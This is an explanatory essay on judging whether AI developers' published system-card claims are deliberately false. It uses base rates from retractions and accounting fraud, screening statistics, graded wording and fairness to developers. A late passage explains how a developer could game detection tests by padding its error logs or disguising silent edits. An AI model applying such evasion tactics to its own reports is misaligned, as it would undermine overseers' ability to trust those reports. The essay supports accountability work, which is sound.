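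Fang and colleagues reached a higher figure than earlier researchers partly because they read government misconduct reports, news coverage and the website Retraction Watch as well as the journals' retraction notices. These other sources changed the apparent cause of 158 retractions. One notice cited "flaws in methodological execution and data analysis", although Harvard University's investigation of the same article had found many instances of fabricated and falsified data. Authors often write these notices themselves, and journals often publish them before an investigation ends. US government investigations took 20 months on average.

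The share of retractions attributed to misconduct also depends on the period studied and how the reasons for retraction are coded. Nath and colleagues studied 395 articles retracted between 1982 and 2002 and attributed 27.1% to misconduct and 61.8% to unintentional error, as summarised in *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature*. *Retractions in Rheumatology*, a recent study of 381 retractions in that field, found misconduct in 75.3%.

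The next table applies the evidence from the invented weapons case to five of these starting points. The last column allows for the possibility that the silent edit and the refusal had the same cause.

| Source of the starting point | Deliberate share | Probability of deceit, clues independent | Probability of deceit, two clues sharing a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholz, restatements in 2006 | 2% | 36% | 17% |
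| Plumlee and Yohn, companies' own explanations | 3% | 46% | 24% |
| Karpoff and colleagues, fraud charges | 11% | 76% | 55% |
| Hennes and colleagues, sorting rule | 26% | 91% | 78% |
| Fang and colleagues, fraud against error | 67% | 98% | 95% |

So the same evidence can support anything from 17% to 98%. The retraction figure is almost certainly too high for AI disclosures, because journals retract an article only when it is badly wrong and usually just correct smaller mistakes, whereas most errors in a system card are small. Restatements are a closer match, and an analyst could reasonably assess the case at both 2% and 25%. If the conclusion changes between them, the evidence isn't strong enough for an accusation of deceit.

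### Why AI has no labelled cases

All of these base rates come from people who could look up how a large number of cases ended. In accounting, the SEC can demand documents and publishes what it finds. Dechow and colleagues reviewed 2,190 of its enforcement releases from 1982 to 2005 and found 676 companies that had misstated their accounts. Even this collection is skewed, because the SEC has a limited budget and picks cases where the evidence is strong, often because the company has already admitted a mistake or a whistleblower has come forward. The collection also leaves out clever frauds that nobody noticed.

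AI developers have published system cards for only a few years, and no regulator has a comparable record of rulings on them. California's law may not produce one, because its ban on misleading statements dates only from January 2026 and much of what the state learns will stay private. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) explains that from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish information on safety incidents only in anonymised, aggregated form. Researchers won't be able to match an incident to what a named company said about it. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers send to the same office are confidential.

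Using the developers' own explanations as labels would repeat the mistake Fang and colleagues found in the retraction notices. A usable collection needs at least two labels for each case, one for the cause the company gave and one for the cause later evidence supports, both dated. Researchers could then count how often the company's explanation turns out to be wrong.

Collecting enough resolved cases to estimate a base rate would take a long time. If 10% of cases were deliberate, researchers would need about 140 resolved cases to estimate that share to within 5 percentage points. Only about 14 of those would be deliberate, far too few to measure likelihood ratios well. Until someone collects these cases, every base rate for AI developers is borrowed from elsewhere or guessed, and an analyst should say which.

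### What screening costs

Automated checks make it easy to test every claim that every developer publishes, but most of the work then goes into dealing with false alarms. Suppose a test correctly classifies 90% of deliberate misstatements and 90% of honest errors, and an analyst runs it on 1,000 misstatements, of which 100 are deliberate. It flags 90 of the deliberate misstatements and 90 of the 900 honest errors, so half of the accusations are wrong. If only 20 are deliberate, it flags 18 of them and 98 of the 980 honest errors, so 84% of the accusations are wrong.

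A second test makes accusations much more reliable if its errors are independent of the first's. If the analyst applies such a test, as accurate as the first, to the 180 flagged cases in the first example, 81 deliberate and nine innocent cases remain flagged, so nine in ten accusations are right. However, requiring both tests misses 19 of the 100 deliberate cases.

False alarms are a much worse problem in accounting. In *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, Beneish and Vorst (2021) compared seven fraud prediction models and found that even the best produced more than 100 false alarms for every fraud they caught. In an example from an article by Indiana University's Kelley School of Business, about 60 of 10,000 listed companies commit fraud. The newer models catch 42 of them and wrongly flag 3,976 other companies. Beneish, who has advised accounting firms, said in the article that their lawyers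 resisted using such models because they feared litigation over false positives.

Beneish and Vorst found that several fraud-prediction models were still worthwhile for regulators, who can open only a limited number of investigations and do relatively little harm to a company they investigate by mistake. Publishing a model's output as a list of suspects, however, is harmful.

Running many checks on the same document creates false alarms of its own. If an analyst puts a faultless system card through 20 independent checks, each at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

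1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Across eight developers, those 160 checks would produce eight false alarms on average. An analyst could easily write eight articles about them.

One common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of checks. Each of the 20 checks is then tested at the 0.25% level, and the chance of any false alarm falls to just under 5%. But the checks also miss more real discrepancies at the stricter level. A check that would detect a discrepancy 80% of the time at the 5% level would detect it only 41% of the time at the 0.25% level. Following up each alarm with fresh data is usually better, because a fluke seldom repeats. In either case, the analyst should publish the number of checks, including those that the developer passed.

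### Choosing the words

How certain an analyst should be before making an accusation depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a false accusation is k times as harmful as letting a real deceit pass, the analyst should accuse only when the probability of deceit is above k/(k + 1). An analyst who thinks it nine times as harmful needs a probability above 90%, so the 75% in the invented case isn't enough. Since the ratios behind that 75% are guesses, even 90% would be a poor basis for calling someone a liar without a supporting document or witness.

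Graded wording lets the analyst publish what the evidence does establish. The grades below aren't a strict ranking, because a claim can be misleading without being false, or both careless and misleading.

| Wording | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| "Wrong" | The developer's own correction, or a matched measurement that differs by more than chance can explain |
| "Unsupported" | The developer's published tests or rules, read as a whole, don't lead to its conclusion |
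| "Misleading" | A specific fact that the developer left out or played down, and that would change an ordinary reader's conclusion |
| "Careless" | A specific check that a competent team would have made, and that would probably have caught the problem |
| "Reckless" | A dated record showing that someone who approved the claim had received a serious warning and published without resolving it |
| "Knowingly false" | A record or first-hand witness showing that someone responsible for the claim believed at the time that it was false |

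Llama 4's leaderboard score was "misleading" as an advertisement for the downloadable model, although Meta had labelled the tested version experimental. "Unsupported" fits OpenAI's assurance that it had activated the safeguards associated with GPT-5.3-Codex's rating, though Fortune reported that OpenAI calls its framework's wording "ambiguous". "Careless" fits Anthropic's February statement about how it trained its models' reasoning, because checking a modest sample would probably have revealed the technical error that exposed chains of thought in about 8% of episodes.

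None of those three cases reaches "reckless" or "knowingly false" on the public record. A finding at the higher grades should also name the person or role. If an engineer invented a score and an unsuspecting manager published it, it is fair to write "a member of the test team supplied a false figure" but not "the company lied."

Calling a claim about catastrophic risk "careless" is a more serious charge than it sounds, because it implies that the claim wasn't reasonable enough to qualify for the exemption in California's law. A court would still have to decide whether the developer broke that law.

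Calling something an "honest error" also requires evidence, because it credits the team with reasonable care, which an outsider can rarely confirm. If the cause is unknown, "wrong, cause not established" is better. For the hypothetical weapons test, the finding might read: "The published score was 14 points too low. The company blamed a fault, but the fault doesn't explain the gap, and the company has declined an inspection that could explain it. The evidence doesn't show whether anyone knew the score was wrong."

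### Fairness to the accused

The developer should see the finding before anyone else. The analyst sends the exact claim in dispute, the evidence, the calculations and the proposed wording, and sets a deadline that allows time to search old logs. Two weeks seems reasonable for an ordinary benchmark score, but a shorter deadline may be justified when people are relying on the claim for their safety. The developer's reply should appear next to the finding.

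A bare denial hardly changes the odds that a misstatement was deliberate, because honest and dishonest companies both deny wrongdoing. Silence isn't much more informative, since lawyers often advise it. A reply is useful when it contains details outsiders can check, such as the number of correct answers or the version of the marking program. If the reply changes the finding after publication, the analyst should date and explain the correction, as they would expect a developer to.

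Competing developers should get the same checks. Suppose an analyst distrusts one developer and runs 20 tests on it, each at the 5% level, but only two on its competitor. If both are honest, the distrusted company has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm and its competitor about 10%. The published comparison would seem to confirm the analyst's suspicion. Choosing the tests before looking at any company's results prevents this. Before publishing, it also helps to swap a rival's name into the draft and check whether the wording still seems fair.

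Analysts should disclose their own conflicts of interest, including money from developers or their investors, past jobs, shares, job applications, friendships and any dispute with the company they are judging. Someone who uses a language model to classify errors should name the model, because it may be biased when grading its own developer's mistakes, as when Claude grades Anthropic's or a GPT model grades OpenAI's. Even analysts with no ties have an incentive to accuse, because an accusation attracts more readers than a finding that clears the developer. They can reduce this incentive by promising in advance to publish either outcome.

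The hardest unfairness to avoid is punishing the developers who disclose most. There is evidence that this happens in financial regulation. *Do More Transparent Corporate Actions Following a Restatement Influence the SEC's Decision* (Files, 2009) studied 1,249 restatements, of which about 10% led to SEC sanctions. Companies that had started an independent investigation of themselves had 344% higher odds of a sanction, which means a risk of about 33% for a company that would otherwise have had a 10% risk. Announcing the restatement in the headline of a press release, instead of further down, raised the odds by 68%.

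Companies may investigate themselves mainly when the misconduct is serious, which would explain part of this. Files (2011), in *SEC Enforcement*, controlled for several measures of severity, but those measures may not capture everything a company knew. Files also found that companies that had investigated themselves paid smaller penalties when the SEC acted, and that prompt disclosure reduced both the risk of a sanction and its size.

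Under the sorting rule that Hennes and colleagues used, hiring a forensic accountant marks a restatement as intentional. The drawback of applying this rule to AI is that an analyst would count OpenAI's decision to let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face break-in as a sign of guilt.

*Cooperation & Liaison between Universities & Editors (CLUE)*, a set of recommendations on handling suspected research misconduct, advises journals to state clearly why they are retracting an article, because honest researchers may keep quiet about their mistakes if they fear readers will assume misconduct. It also recommends praising people who report their own errors. An analyst can apply this by crediting a developer for faults it disclosed without pressure, and by recording a missing change log as "unknown" instead of "no errors". Analysts shouldn't rank companies by raw counts of corrections,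 since a developer that starts publishing its trivial mistakes would fall in the ranking without becoming less honest.

Developers will also adapt once they know the tests. Suppose nine of a company's ten logged errors had made it look better, which gives a sign-test p-value of 0.011. If the company then logs three trivial mistakes that had made it look worse, the count becomes nine of 13 and the p-value rises to 0.13, which is no longer suspicious. A company can also avoid making a silent edit by adding a bland note about a "configuration issue". As deceptive companies learn to do this, the likelihood ratio for a silent edit falls towards 1, and it could drop below 1 if only careless, honest companies still edit silently.

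Keeping the methods secret so that developers can't adapt to them would be a mistake, because the accused couldn't check the reasoning. Analysts can publish the method and withhold only the choice of what to test, as the researchers in Gujarat did when they remeasured a random sample of readings. Fresh questions and surprise reruns are much harder to prepare for than a check on wording or digits. Some adaptation is also useful, because a developer that starts reporting the number of correct answers and the number of runs, just to avoid being flagged by the GRIM test, lets others check its scores.
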